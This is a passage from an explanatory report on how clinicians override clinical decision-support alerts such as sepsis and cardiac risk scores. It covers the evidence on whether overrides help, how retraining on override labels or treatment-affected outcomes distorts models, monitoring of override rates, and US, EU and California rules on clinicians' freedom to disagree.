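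The same rule can justify ignoring every alert from poor software. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that, in two county emergency departments, sepsis followed only 7.6% of alerts within six hours. A doctor who dismissed all of them unread would meet even the 10% limit. With TREWS, 26.9% of evaluated patients had sepsis, so a doctor who did the same would exceed both limits.

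The average risk among dismissed patients can hide both good and bad decisions. If 12,000 of them had a 5% chance of sepsis, the other 5,599 would have had a chance of about 29%, well above either limit. Clinicians would have been right to dismiss the larger group but wrong to dismiss the smaller one. The hospital would gain most from identifying the patients in the smaller group, and the findings on severe illness and missing symptoms suggest where to start looking for them.

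The rule also assumes that patients whose alerts are dismissed never get treatment, which is often false. At least 712 of the 2,215 septic patients received antibiotics within a day of the alert, and others were already taking them when it appeared. For these patients, the dismissal at most delayed treatment. If later treatment preserves half of the benefit, a ratio of nine to one becomes 4.5 to one, the limit rises to about 18%, and the dismissals fall within it.

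Clinicians can also defer treatment and repeat a lactate test, which costs far less than a course of antibiotics and fluids. If the test's expected benefit to a septic patient is 50 times its cost, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of sepsis is above about 2%. Many alerts that don't justify antibiotics would therefore justify another test.

### Did confirming the alert save lives?

A later study followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had identified before they received antibiotics. According to the review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, confirmation within three hours was associated with an adjusted mortality 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%, which implies a fall from roughly 18% to 14%. A possible reason is that these patients were treated earlier. Henry and colleagues had found in their own data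 that patients with a confirmation within three hours got their first antibiotic order an adjusted median of 1.85 hours sooner.

Confirming an alert could well save lives by speeding up treatment. But clinicians were not randomly assigned to confirm or dismiss alerts, so the result has several other possible explanations. Clinicians tended to dismiss alerts about septic patients who were severely ill in general, and such patients are more likely to die whether or not anyone confirms the alert. The comparison group also included patients whose alerts clinicians answered late or never. A late answer can be a sign of an overstretched ward, where tests and treatment are also late.

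A doctor may also have decided to treat before she confirms a TREWS alert. If she already suspects sepsis and is about to order antibiotics, she will naturally confirm it. Her patient then does well because she recognised the illness early, and would have done equally well without the alert. Researchers can adjust for age and recorded severity, but not for a suspicion she didn't record.

Randomised trials give some reason for caution about whether sepsis alerts reduce deaths. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, a meta-analysis, found a risk ratio for death of 0.69 in non-randomised studies but 0.85 in randomised ones, where the reduction was not statistically significant. There is better evidence that alerts speed up treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a trial with 598 emergency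 patients in which a sepsis flag, combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist, cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3.

These trials compare having an alert with not having one, so they don't show what happens when a clinician rejects an alert. Hospitals can't tell doctors to confirm alerts at random, but they could randomly choose half of all dismissed alerts and send a second clinician to see those patients. If these patients did better than the other half, some of the dismissals had been harmful mistakes.

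### Three studies of disagreement

Other researchers have followed patients whose clinicians disagreed with a score. *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin (HEART)* (Wang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) covers chest pain in six Texas emergency departments. *Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU* (Wu, Shirley and colleagues, 2025) compares doctors at the Cleveland Clinic with a machine-learning model. *DeepCARS-Identified High-Risk Patients* (Jang, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) covers alerts about cardiac arrest risk at a university hospital in Busan, South Korea.

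| Study | What clinicians did | What happened to these patients | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Admitted 2,101 patients with a low-risk score | 1.90% had a major cardiac event within 30 days | 0.26% of 31,291 low-risk patients sent home |
| Wu and colleagues | Sent patients out of intensive care when the model rated them unready | 2.23 times the risk of readmission or death within 72 hours | Patients the model rated ready |
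| Jang and colleagues | Only observed 341 patients with a high-risk score | 1.8% died in hospital | 38.2% of 489 high-risk patients for whom doctors took further action |

The clinicians look good in the first and third studies and bad in the second. All three results need some unpacking.

The HEART score gives up to two points each for the patient's history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Doctors often send home patients with fewer than four points. In Texas, doctors admitted 6.3% of these low-risk patients anyway, and after adjustment the admitted patients had 5.16 times the odds of a major cardiac event (95% confidence interval 3.40 to 7.82).

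However, 29 of the 40 events in the admitted group were procedures to open or bypass a narrowed artery. Doctors choose whether to do these procedures, and they are more likely to find a narrowed artery in someone they have admitted for tests. The override may therefore have led to some of the events that make it look correct. Heart attacks were about equally rare in both groups, at 0.05% and 0.04%. Deaths or heart attacks occurred in 0.52% of the admitted patients, compared with 0.10% of those sent home. This fivefold difference is unadjusted and consists almost entirely of deaths from any cause. The doctors seem to have been good at picking out sicker patients, but there is little sign that they found heart attacks the score had missed.

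The doctors did use facts that the score leaves out. They were more likely to admit patients with heart failure, kidney disease or a change between two troponin tests, while the score counts only the last troponin result. Wang and colleagues added the doctors' decisions to a statistical model that included the HEART score and other patient details. This improved the model's ability to rank patients who had an event above those who didn't from 0.80 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is a good test for any override because it measures only what clinicians add to the model. However, the published list of variables in that model doesn't include the change in troponin, so a score that included it might capture part of the gain without a doctor.

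Extra information can still lead to too many admissions. About 98% of the admitted patients had no event. Under the decision rule, admitting these patients as a group made sense only if the benefit to a patient who would have an event was more than about 52 times the harm of an unnecessary stay.

The doctors in the Cleveland study never saw the model's predictions, so they could not overrule them. Wu and colleagues ran the model afterwards on records from April and May 2020. Its predictions matched the doctors' decisions on 84.5% of 1,986 patient-days, mostly days when both favored keeping the patient in intensive care. Doctors discharged patients on 209 of the patient-days, and the model rated the patient unready on 120 of those 209, so in live use it would have contradicted more than half of the discharges.

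The higher risk among those patients is a reason to take such objections seriously, although the estimate is imprecise. The paper's abstract gives the relative risk as 2.32, and the confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 4.9. Only 30 patients in the whole test group died or returned to intensive care within 72 hours. A doctor may also have known that a patient wasn't quite ready to leave intensive care but needed the bed for someone sicker. Moving the patient could be the right decision for the hospital even if it raised that patient's risk.

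Wu and colleagues read the charts to find out why the doctors and the model had disagreed on 307 patient-days:

| Explanation | Patient-days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Patient was medically ready, and usually left later that day | 193 | 63% |
| Doctors had a clinical reason for a longer stay, such as a procedure or new confusion | 61 | 20% |
| Doctors wanted to watch the patient for longer | 28 | 9% |
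| The model had wrong data, for example about dialysis or oxygen | 25 | 8% |

Most of these disagreements were about a difference of a few hours. In the second and fourth groups, which make up 28% of the total, doctors had good reason to distrust the prediction, and drill-down would have helped them most when the data were wrong. The third group is harder to judge because watching someone's blood pressure for another day might be wise or merely a habit, and we can't tell which from the chart review.

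DeepCARS, the system in Busan, texts the doctor and the nurses' station when a patient's risk score reaches 91. Jang and colleagues studied 830 such patients during a national crisis in which many junior doctors had resigned. Mortality was far higher among the patients whom doctors acted on than among those they only observed, but 194 of the 489 "active interventions" were formal decisions to forgo life support, and 127 of those patients died. Excluding these 194 patients, mortality in the intervention group was 20.3%, still about 11 times as high as in the observed group.

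Hindsight may explain part of that gap, because Jang and colleagues couldn't establish how long after the alert doctors moved a patient to intensive care. If a doctor decided on Monday to observe a patient who then collapsed on Thursday and went to intensive care, the study might have counted the transfer as an active response to the alert instead of a failure of observation. The observed patients also had lower scores on average (92.9 compared with 94.6), so doctors could have based some of their decisions on the score in the alert.

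### What clinicians add, and when they add noise

In nearly all the studies that Paul Meehl reviewed in 1954, formulas did at least as well as clinicians. *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* (Bonadia, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison from Rome, is more favorable to clinicians. It covered 361,927 emergency visits over ten years. Triage nurses had sorted the patients by urgency on arrival, and the researchers later calculated five early warning scores from the same patients' vital signs. They then checked who died or entered intensive care within 24 hours, which happened in 1.17% of visits.

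The nurses scored 0.872 on the same ranking measure as before. The best early warning score, ViEWS, reached 0.875, which was not significantly different, and the other four did worse than the nurses. The nurses' top category held 15,058 patients and included 59.5% of those who died or needed intensive care, while ViEWS would have had to flag roughly 24,000 patients to catch about the same share.

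When the two outcomes are separated, nurses beat all five scores at predicting intensive care, but four of the five scores beat the nurses at predicting death. Bonadia and colleagues offer two explanations. A nurse's rating may help to decide who gets an intensive-care bed, which would make her prediction partly self-fulfilling. Or nurses may look for patients whom urgent treatment can help, and so give a lower priority to someone who is likely to die anyway. If so, the result doesn't show that nurses are worse at predicting death, because they weren't trying to predict it. The researchers lacked complete data on patients' wishes about treatment, which would have helped to test this.

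Nurses had information that these scores lacked. Besides knowing the vital signs, they could see whether the patient looked grey or was struggling to speak, and could ask the ambulance crew what had happened. This helps because some dangerous conditions hardly change the vital signs at first. Bonadia and colleagues add that triage may be a good place to learn, because nurses see many similar patients and quickly find out what happened to them. A doctor who dismisses a sepsis alert at the end of a shift may never hear that the patient got worse.

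This suggests that an override is more likely to help when the clinician has information the software lacks, as in Meehl's example of the broken leg, or knows that one of its inputs is wrong. It is less likely to help when she gives the same laboratory values a different weight. The software's weights are usually based on the outcomes of thousands of patients, while she remembers only a few patients, and probably the most dramatic cases.

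Overrides add noise when they depend on something unrelated to the patient's risk. In the Texas study, the adjusted odds that doctors would admit a low-risk patient were five times as high at one hospital as at another. The hospitals may have differed in their beds or follow-up clinics, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Some patients probably stayed overnight because of the hospital they chose.

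Doctors there also had 25% lower odds of admitting Black patients, and 30% lower odds of admitting Hispanic patients, than white patients with similar recorded characteristics. Black patients had fewer recorded cardiac events, but this doesn't show that the difference was justified, because most of the events were procedures, which patients are less likely to get if they aren't admitted. An override rate that varies by race or ethnicity needs investigation even when overrides overall predict outcomes well.

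### When the software is the better diagnostician

Most of the scores in these studies are simple or several years old, and newer systems are much stronger. "Building Medical Superintelligence" (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports a study in *Science* that compared the company's MAI-DxO system with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

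Suppose a doctor and a system with those emergency scores (47% and 80%) diagnose the same patients, and their mistakes are independent. Only the software would be right in 42.4% of cases (0.80 × 0.53), and only the doctor in 9.4% (0.20 × 0.47). So when exactly one of them is right, it would be the doctor less than one time in five. In practice, cases that are hard for one are often hard for the other, which would make the doctor's share even smaller. A doctor who overrode the software whenever her own diagnosis differed would make her patients considerably worse off.

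This calculation assumes the doctor has no information that the software lacks. In a simulated case, anyone who asks can get the relevant information, but on a ward someone has to notice that the patient is confused, or that the blood sample came from the wrong arm, before any software can take it into account. When the software is strong, reinterpreting the same data is a much worse reason to override it, but an error in the record or a new examination finding, such as a rigid abdomen, is almost as good a reason as before.

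Better predictions also don't guarantee better care. Bonadia and colleagues cite an automated emergency-department tool that predicted more accurately than clinicians but didn't improve the outcomes that matter to patients. Deciding how to act on a prediction also requires a judgement about benefits and harms. Even if software estimated the chance of sepsis perfectly, a patient with severe heart failure could have good reason to refuse the fluids used to treat it.

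As diagnostic software improves, the most useful way for clinicians to disagree with a score may be to enter the fact they think it missed. A surgeon who thinks that steroids explain her patient's white-cell count could enter the drug and dose and rerun the estimate. If the risk falls from 0.62 to 0.30, the first estimate lacked information she had. If it stays at 0.62, the software may already have accounted for the steroids, and she has a reason to examine the patient again before dismissing the flag.

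## What happens to the model when clinicians change its labels

When a surgeon changes a patient's label from "possible sepsis" to "sepsis unlikely", the software may only show the new label to her colleagues, or it may also hold back later alerts about that patient. The hospital may count the change as a false alarm in a performance report. The developers may also use the new label to train the next version of the model, in which case it will affect other patients.

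TREWS did at least the first three. Everyone could see a clinician's evaluation, a clinician could pause an alert, and the hospitals' teams received weekly emails about how staff had responded. It is unclear whether TREWS did the fourth. Henry and colleagues write that the model "learns from provider behavior over time", but they don't say which behaviour, or whether a patient whose alert was dismissed counted in training as not having sepsis. The phrase could equally mean that the model took account of doctors' orders when it recalculated a patient's risk. The developers also learned from clinicians, whose feedback led them, for example, to delay alerts.

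### What an override records

An override records what one clinician believed at one moment. The surgeon dismissed the flag at 15:25, and the night doctor diagnosed sepsis at 22:52. If the developers use the surgeon's dismissal as the label for the whole admission, they train the model on a septic patient marked "no sepsis".

Many overrides don't reflect what the clinician believes about the patient. Most of those in the hypertension trial meant "not now", and the recorded reasons are often useless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined about 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Staff selected no reason for 37.7% of them, and 68% of the 13,461 reasons they typed in were nonsense such as "Gjgfh".

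The probability that the software shows first may influence the clinician's label. If it does, a model trained on that label is partly trained on its own output.

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, sort overrides by cause, because each cause calls for a different response:

| Why the clinician overrode the advice | Example | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| She knew something the software didn't | The patient has stopped taking a medicine | The model's inputs |
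| She disagreed about the same facts | Potassium is too high for the drug | The recommendation |
| She had no time | She will discuss it next week | Nothing; leave it out of training |
| A local rule forbade it | A cardiologist must approve the drug | The software's account of local rules |
| She didn't feel able to carry it out | She has never started this drug | Support for the clinician |

Only the second is a direct reason to change what the model recommends. Clinicians rarely say which one applies, so developers have to infer it.

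The last cause can do the most damage. Suppose software recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that keeps people with heart failure out of hospital, and 35 of 50 primary care clinicians refer the patient to a cardiologist instead because they lack experience with it. A model that counts every answer equally will stop recommending a good drug. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias and propose giving more weight to skilled clinicians:

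weight = b₀ + b₁ × skill

Suppose skill, which runs from 0 to 1, is 0.2 for the 35 who override and 0.9 for the 15 who accept. With b₀ = 0.1 and b₁ = 0.9, the overrides carry a total weight of 9.8 and the acceptances 13.7, so the drug stays. With both constants at 0.5, the overrides outweigh the acceptances, 21 to 14.3. The remedy therefore works only if the weights depend strongly enough on skill.

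The proposed method also needs a fair way to measure clinicians' skill. It rates them partly by how well the model predicts their decisions, so a doctor who keeps spotting a real error in the model could look unskilled. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and propose checking the trained model against patients' outcomes. They have not yet published a test of the framework.

### How a model can learn to miss patients

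Clinicians using TREWS were more likely to dismiss alerts for septic patients who lacked typical signs such as a fever. This invented example shows what could happen if developers retrained a model on such dismissals. For simplicity, the clinicians in the example correctly dismiss every alert for a patient without sepsis.

| | Typical signs | Few typical signs |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 200 | 200 |
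| Patients with sepsis | 100 (50%) | 60 (30%) |
| Alerts clinicians confirm | 90 | 24 |
| Risk the retrained model learns | 45% | 12% |
| Flagged at a threshold of 20% | Yes | No |

The clinicians are right about 354 of the 400 patients, or 88.5%. But their mistakes are concentrated in one group, and the retrained model stops flagging patients in that group. Before the retraining, clinicians caught 24 of the group's 60 septic patients. Without flags they might recognise 12, and the next retrained model would then estimate the group's risk at 6%.

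Meanwhile, the performance report would look better, because the share of flags that clinicians judged correct would rise from 28.5% (114 of 400) to 45% (90 of 200). Clinicians would no longer dismiss flags for atypical patients, because the model would no longer raise them. Singh and colleagues call this the no-self-correction problem, and suggest that hospitals track the recommendations a system has stopped making as well as those it still makes.

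If the developers had trained the model on accurate later diagnoses, both groups would have stayed above the threshold. However, training on outcomes also presents a difficulty.

### When treatment makes a correct flag look false

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes software that predicts which patients with sepsis will develop low blood pressure within six hours. When a doctor responds to a warning by giving fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure never falls, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record.

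Suppose the software flags 100 of 1,000 patients and treatment prevents half of the falls in blood pressure that it correctly predicts:

| | If nobody acted on the flags | After treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients whose pressure falls | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients whose pressure falls | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% (40 of 50) | 67% (20 of 30) |

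The software hasn't changed and 20 patients are better off, but the records now make its flags look half as reliable. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the model will underestimate how dangerous the warning signs are.

The opposite can happen when a prediction leads doctors to withhold treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model gives a stem-cell transplant patient 9%, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, and the recorded death makes the model look accurate. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts 0% for similar patients.

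Predictions of future events such as shock or death are the most susceptible to these effects. Flags for sepsis that is already present are less susceptible, because antibiotics don't change whether the patient had an infection.

In simulations, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured how large the distortion can be. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, recorded sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and positive predictive value by about 65%, although the model was as good as before. Their correction for positive predictive value amounts to

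true value = recorded value + (events prevented ÷ patients flagged)

In the example above, that is 20% + 20 ÷ 100, or the original 40%. The number of events that treatment prevented, 20 in this case, is hard to know, so Ansari and colleagues estimate it from the treatment's effect and from how much more often patients receive that treatment once the software is in use. The estimate recovered the true figures in their simulations, but on a real ward it would be wrong if doctors chose whom to treat for reasons missing from the record. The method also assumes one prediction per patient or hospital stay, so it doesn't suit a sepsis monitor that recalculates the score all day.

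### What simulations of retraining found

Researchers have known about this problem since at least 2019, when Lenert, Matheny and Walsh published *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...* *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) examined how clinicians who act on an imperfect model change the data that later models learn from. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) showed that replacing a score that already guides care can produce a new score that misestimates risk.

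Scotland faced this problem with SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that family doctors could already see version 3 while version 4 was under development. Suppose a patient has a 40% risk of admission, and a doctor who sees the old score provides extra care that lowers the risk to 25%. The new model learns to predict 25%. If it replaces the old one and the doctor decides that 25% doesn't justify extra care, the patient's risk returns to 40%.

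The best-known figures come from a 2023 simulation by Vaid and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York, based on 130,000 critical care admissions. They measured specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom the model leaves unflagged. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* reports that a model predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining, with sensitivity held at 90%. If 900 patients survive and specificity falls from 80% to 60%, false alarms double from 180 to 360.

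Using one model could also make another perform worse. A model predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when the researchers built it after a kidney-injury model had come into use. When both were introduced together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). A hospital that retrains its sepsis model would therefore need to know which other software had influenced its patients' care.

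These losses depend on how often doctors follow the software and how well the treatment works, both of which researchers have to assume in a simulation. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) bases its assumptions on CHARTwatch, which has predicted deterioration on medical wards at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since 2020. The researchers surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34, and their agreement was associated with what they did next. In the simulated scenario closest to CHARTwatch, an alert prevented the outcome about 10% of the time.

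At that rate, each retraining lowered the model's score on the usual ranking measure by less than 2%, though the losses added up over repeated retraining. This is much more reassuring than the Mount Sinai result, but the two results use different measures, and specificity at one threshold can fall more than the ranking score does. A more effective alert would also contaminate the data more.

Colacci and colleagues found that removing every patient who had an alert but no bad outcome before retraining the model may help. However, in the blood-pressure example, this would delete the 20 patients whom treatment saved along with the 60 false alarms. The only flagged patients left would be the 20 whose pressure fell, so the new model could greatly overestimate the risk for patients like them.

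A model can also get worse when left alone. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems that nobody retrained or adjusted, and none kept the performance it had shown in validation. Predicted risks typically drifted away from actual event rates before the systems became noticeably worse at ranking patients by risk. Missing inputs and late data were early signs of trouble, but outcome records often arrived too late to serve as a warning.

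### What override rates can reveal

Overrides also arrive early, which makes them useful for monitoring even when they are poor training data. If a laboratory starts to report lactate in mg/dL instead of mmol/L, a normal 1.0 becomes 9. Software that misses the change will flag healthy patients, and staff will start to dismiss nearly every alert that day. A slow rise in dismissals over a year would more likely mean that the model is drifting or that the hospital's patients have changed.

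In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) searched for such faults across the Mayo Clinic's hospitals. They examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff between January and June 2023, excluding warnings about drug interactions and drug allergies. They ranked the alerts by how often staff overrode them and looked for sudden changes, first across the whole system and then by hospital, profession and department. A panel of more than 30 clinicians and technical staff discussed why people overrode the worst ones. When the panel didn't recognise an alert, the researchers interviewed the people who had built it and those who received it.

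Just 11 alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. Eight of them were steady, including these three:

| Alert | Times shown | Override rate | The panel's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home medicines not verified | 303,166 | 99% | It appears if a doctor starts before the pharmacist has finished |
| Suicidal thoughts | 141,431 | 98% | A listed diagnosis such as depression triggers it, whatever the reason for admission |
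| Early screening for discharge | 120,552 | 86% | Compliance rules require it |

The other three had risen sharply. One warned that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection, and its overrides jumped in April 2023, around the time Mayo ended universal masking for COVID-19. The technical team found no error in its logic. Most of the overrides came from one hospital, where many nurses were new and felt that checking isolation rules was the infection-control team's job. A dashboard could show the jump, but the researchers had to talk to nurses to learn the reason. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending the alert silently to the infection-control team instead. They give no before-and-after figures for the redesign, so it isn't clear how much the change helped.

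A high override rate alone doesn't show that an alert is bad. Staff overrode the discharge alert 86% of the time, but they still acted on it 16,745 times in six months. On the invented ward where 25% of flags are correct, clinicians who judged every flag correctly would override 75% of them, and a 40% override rate would mean that clinicians were accepting many false alarms. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* also warns that close agreement between scores and clinicians' actions may reflect over-reliance, so a low override rate can be a bad sign.

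Ranking alerts by number of overrides also favours finding common nuisances. An alert that appears 20 times a year would never reach Mayo's list, even if all 20 dismissals were dangerous mistakes.

Other hospitals have started to automate the search for causes. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, Siru Liu trained a model on two years of responses to alerts to predict which ones staff would dismiss, then analysed how it made its predictions to suggest changes to the alert rules (*AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams*, VUMC, 2024). *Why do users override alerts?* used a large language model to summarise the comments that staff typed when they overrode alerts. Either approach could save a committee many hours, but a rule that hides whatever staff usually dismiss could also hide alerts for sepsis in patients without a fever. Someone has to check whether those dismissals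 were right before anyone changes the rule.

### Separate records and blind review

A hospital can check the software's score and the clinician's answer against the later outcome only if it keeps all three as separate fields. If the software overwrites its score with the clinician's answer, nobody can compare the two. The hospital also needs to record whether the flag was visible and what treatment followed, or it can't tell a false alarm from a case where treatment prevented the predicted outcome.

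The later outcome may itself be wrong or missing, so clinicians should review a random sample of charts without seeing the score, the flag or the original answer. They need the record of the whole stay to decide whether the patient had sepsis, but they should see only what the surgeon could have known at 15:25 when they judge whether the dismissal was reasonable. The sample should include confirmed flags and patients without flags, because a review of dismissals alone can't find false confirmations or missed patients. The sample needn't be huge. If reviewers find that 25 of 200 dismissals were wrong, the true rate is probably between about 8% and 17%.

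Reviewers still can't see what would have happened without the flag. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) proposes adding randomness to the alerts and giving the affected patients extra weight in the analysis. If the software hid one flag in 20, each of those patients would count 20 times. This method corrected the performance estimates in simulations, but on the invented ward it would hide about three of the 64 flags, and on average nearly one of those patients would be deteriorating. Ansari and colleagues raise the same ethical objection to withholding scores once clinicians depend on them.

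A hospital could instead flag a few randomly chosen patients below the threshold for staff to assess. This could reveal patients the model had learned to miss, though it wouldn't measure the effect of treatment. On the same ward, checking one in 50 of the 936 unflagged patients would mean about 19 extra assessments.

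## Regulation, workplace rules and the freedom to disagree

A surgeon who expects trouble for dismissing a sepsis flag may confirm it even if she doubts that the patient has sepsis. The patient may then get antibiotics he doesn't need, and the hospital's records will wrongly show that a clinician agreed with the software. Her freedom to disagree depends partly on product regulation, which affects what the software shows her. It also depends on her employer, who decides how much time she has and what happens if she is wrong.

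### Why US regulators treat sepsis alerts as devices

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device, which its maker may have to clear with the FDA before selling it. Congress exempted some clinical decision support in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it describes where the agency intends to enforce the rules. To escape regulation as a device, software must meet all four of these criteria:

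1. It doesn't process medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors. A single blood glucose result is acceptable, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and doesn't issue a specific diagnosis or instruction. (If only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers just that one, provided it meets the other criteria.)
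4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion is close to a legal definition of drill-down. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language whom the software is for, which inputs it needs, and how they built and tested it. It also recommends that the output show the relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or corrupted values. One of the agency's examples is a program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It counts as a device because the doctor can't see which information it took from the record, which variables drove the recommendation, or enough about the training data to judge whether the results apply to her patients.

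Urgent software fails the fourth criterion however good its drill-down is. The FDA's reasoning is that a clinician facing a time-critical decision probably won't have time to review the basis for the recommendation, and that time pressure makes automation bias worse. Several of the agency's examples show where this leads:

| What the software does | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Doesn't intend to enforce device rules |
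| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Regulates it as a device |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for planning | Doesn't intend to enforce device rules |
| Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action | Regulates it as a device |
| Detects sepsis or stroke and sends an alert | Regulates it as a device |

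The first two rows could describe almost the same program. A doctor could check one result as easily as the other, and only the time she has to act differs. With a long-term estimate, she can look up the blood pressure reading, repeat it next week and discuss the result with the patient. If the software predicts a heart attack by tomorrow, she may have to act before she has checked anything.

Under this distinction, a sepsis alert is regulated even if a nurse could work out its rule on paper. Some sepsis monitors would also fail the first criterion, because the FDA treats hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings as a pattern.

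The FDA's assumption that nobody has time to review an urgent alert is reasonable as a rule for deciding which software needs outside testing, but a clinician may have time to check some of the evidence. In the invented sepsis case, the surgeon opened the lactate report 13 minutes after the flag. But she couldn't have checked in that time how a model combined 115 inputs, and a night doctor with several sick patients might not have opened the report at all.

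The exemption gives a company that sells a long-term risk calculator a legal reason to add good drill-down, because this can help it avoid device regulation. A company that sells a sepsis alert has to satisfy the FDA that the software works well enough, whether or not it adds drill-down. That review is valuable, but a cleared alert can still be wrong most of the time, as Bayesian Health's was in its validation study. The clinicians who receive such alerts have the greatest need to question them, but the exemption gives their suppliers no incentive to help.

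The boundary is also vague. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the January revision moved the limit on time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth, but didn't change the agency's overall approach and still didn't define "time critical". The National Law Review warns that the term could cover many health care settings. One of the FDA's own examples supports that concern, because the agency counts software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings as time-critical without specifying how soon the admission has to be.

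### What vendors have to disclose

Separate federal rules cover government-certified electronic record systems. From January 2025, these rules required developers to give users access to 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied, including its intended use, training data and validation results. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing this requirement as part of a wider cut in certification rules. A hospital that wants this information for as long as it uses the software would be wise to require it in the contract.

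A new California law, SB 503, has similar requirements. From 1 January 2027, developers of AI-based clinical decision support must give hospitals and clinics summaries of the training data, the performance evaluation and any known risk of biased results. In *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, the law firm Reed Smith expects hospitals to welcome the requirement, because developers are generally unwilling to provide this information.

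Both sets of disclosures describe the model in general. The surgeon could learn from them that the developers tested it on few patients recovering from bowel surgery, which is a good reason for caution. But to learn that today's flag depends on a lactate result from 09:30, she needs drill-down to the patient's own record.

### Europe's power to override

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and decide in any particular situation to "disregard, override or reverse" that output. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, a hospital that uses the system must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority.

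European law treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if it requires an outside body to assess the device before sale, as it does for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A sepsis alert and a ten-year risk calculator would both need a way for clinicians to reject the output, regardless of urgency. The American test, by contrast, mainly determines which of the two the regulator examines.

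Being aware of automation bias is a weaker protection than being able to override a score. A doctor may know that people trust computers too much and still not know which of today's flags is wrong. To act on that awareness, she needs time and something to check.

Hospitals can't yet rely on Article 14 for medical devices, because the Act's original timetable applies it to those devices only from August 2027. Amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would delay this to August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, a hospital that installs a sepsis monitor in December 2026 will use it for months before the duty applies.

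### California's law on professional judgement

California lawmakers passed two bills in 2026 about clinicians who disagree with software. On 30 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 and vetoed AB 2575. The California Nurses Association sponsored both bills, and the California Labor Federation co-sponsored AB 2575.

AB 1979 takes effect on 1 January 2027. The signed text, published in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to preserve professional judgement. Whenever clinical decision support informs a patient's care, the licensed professional must retain "the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". The law also prohibits these organisations from letting AI act on its own to perform any clinical function that requires a licence, or using it to direct unlicensed staff in performing one.

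Lawmakers weakened the main duty several times before it reached the governor:

| Version | What a hospital would have had to do |
|---|---|
| Early | Not use AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgement |
| Next | Not use AI to replace that judgement |
| Next | Ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on the software, and that a professional exercises judgement when approving it |
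| Next | Ensure the same, except that the professional need only retain the ability to exercise judgement |
| Signed | Take reasonable steps to ensure that the professional retains that ability |

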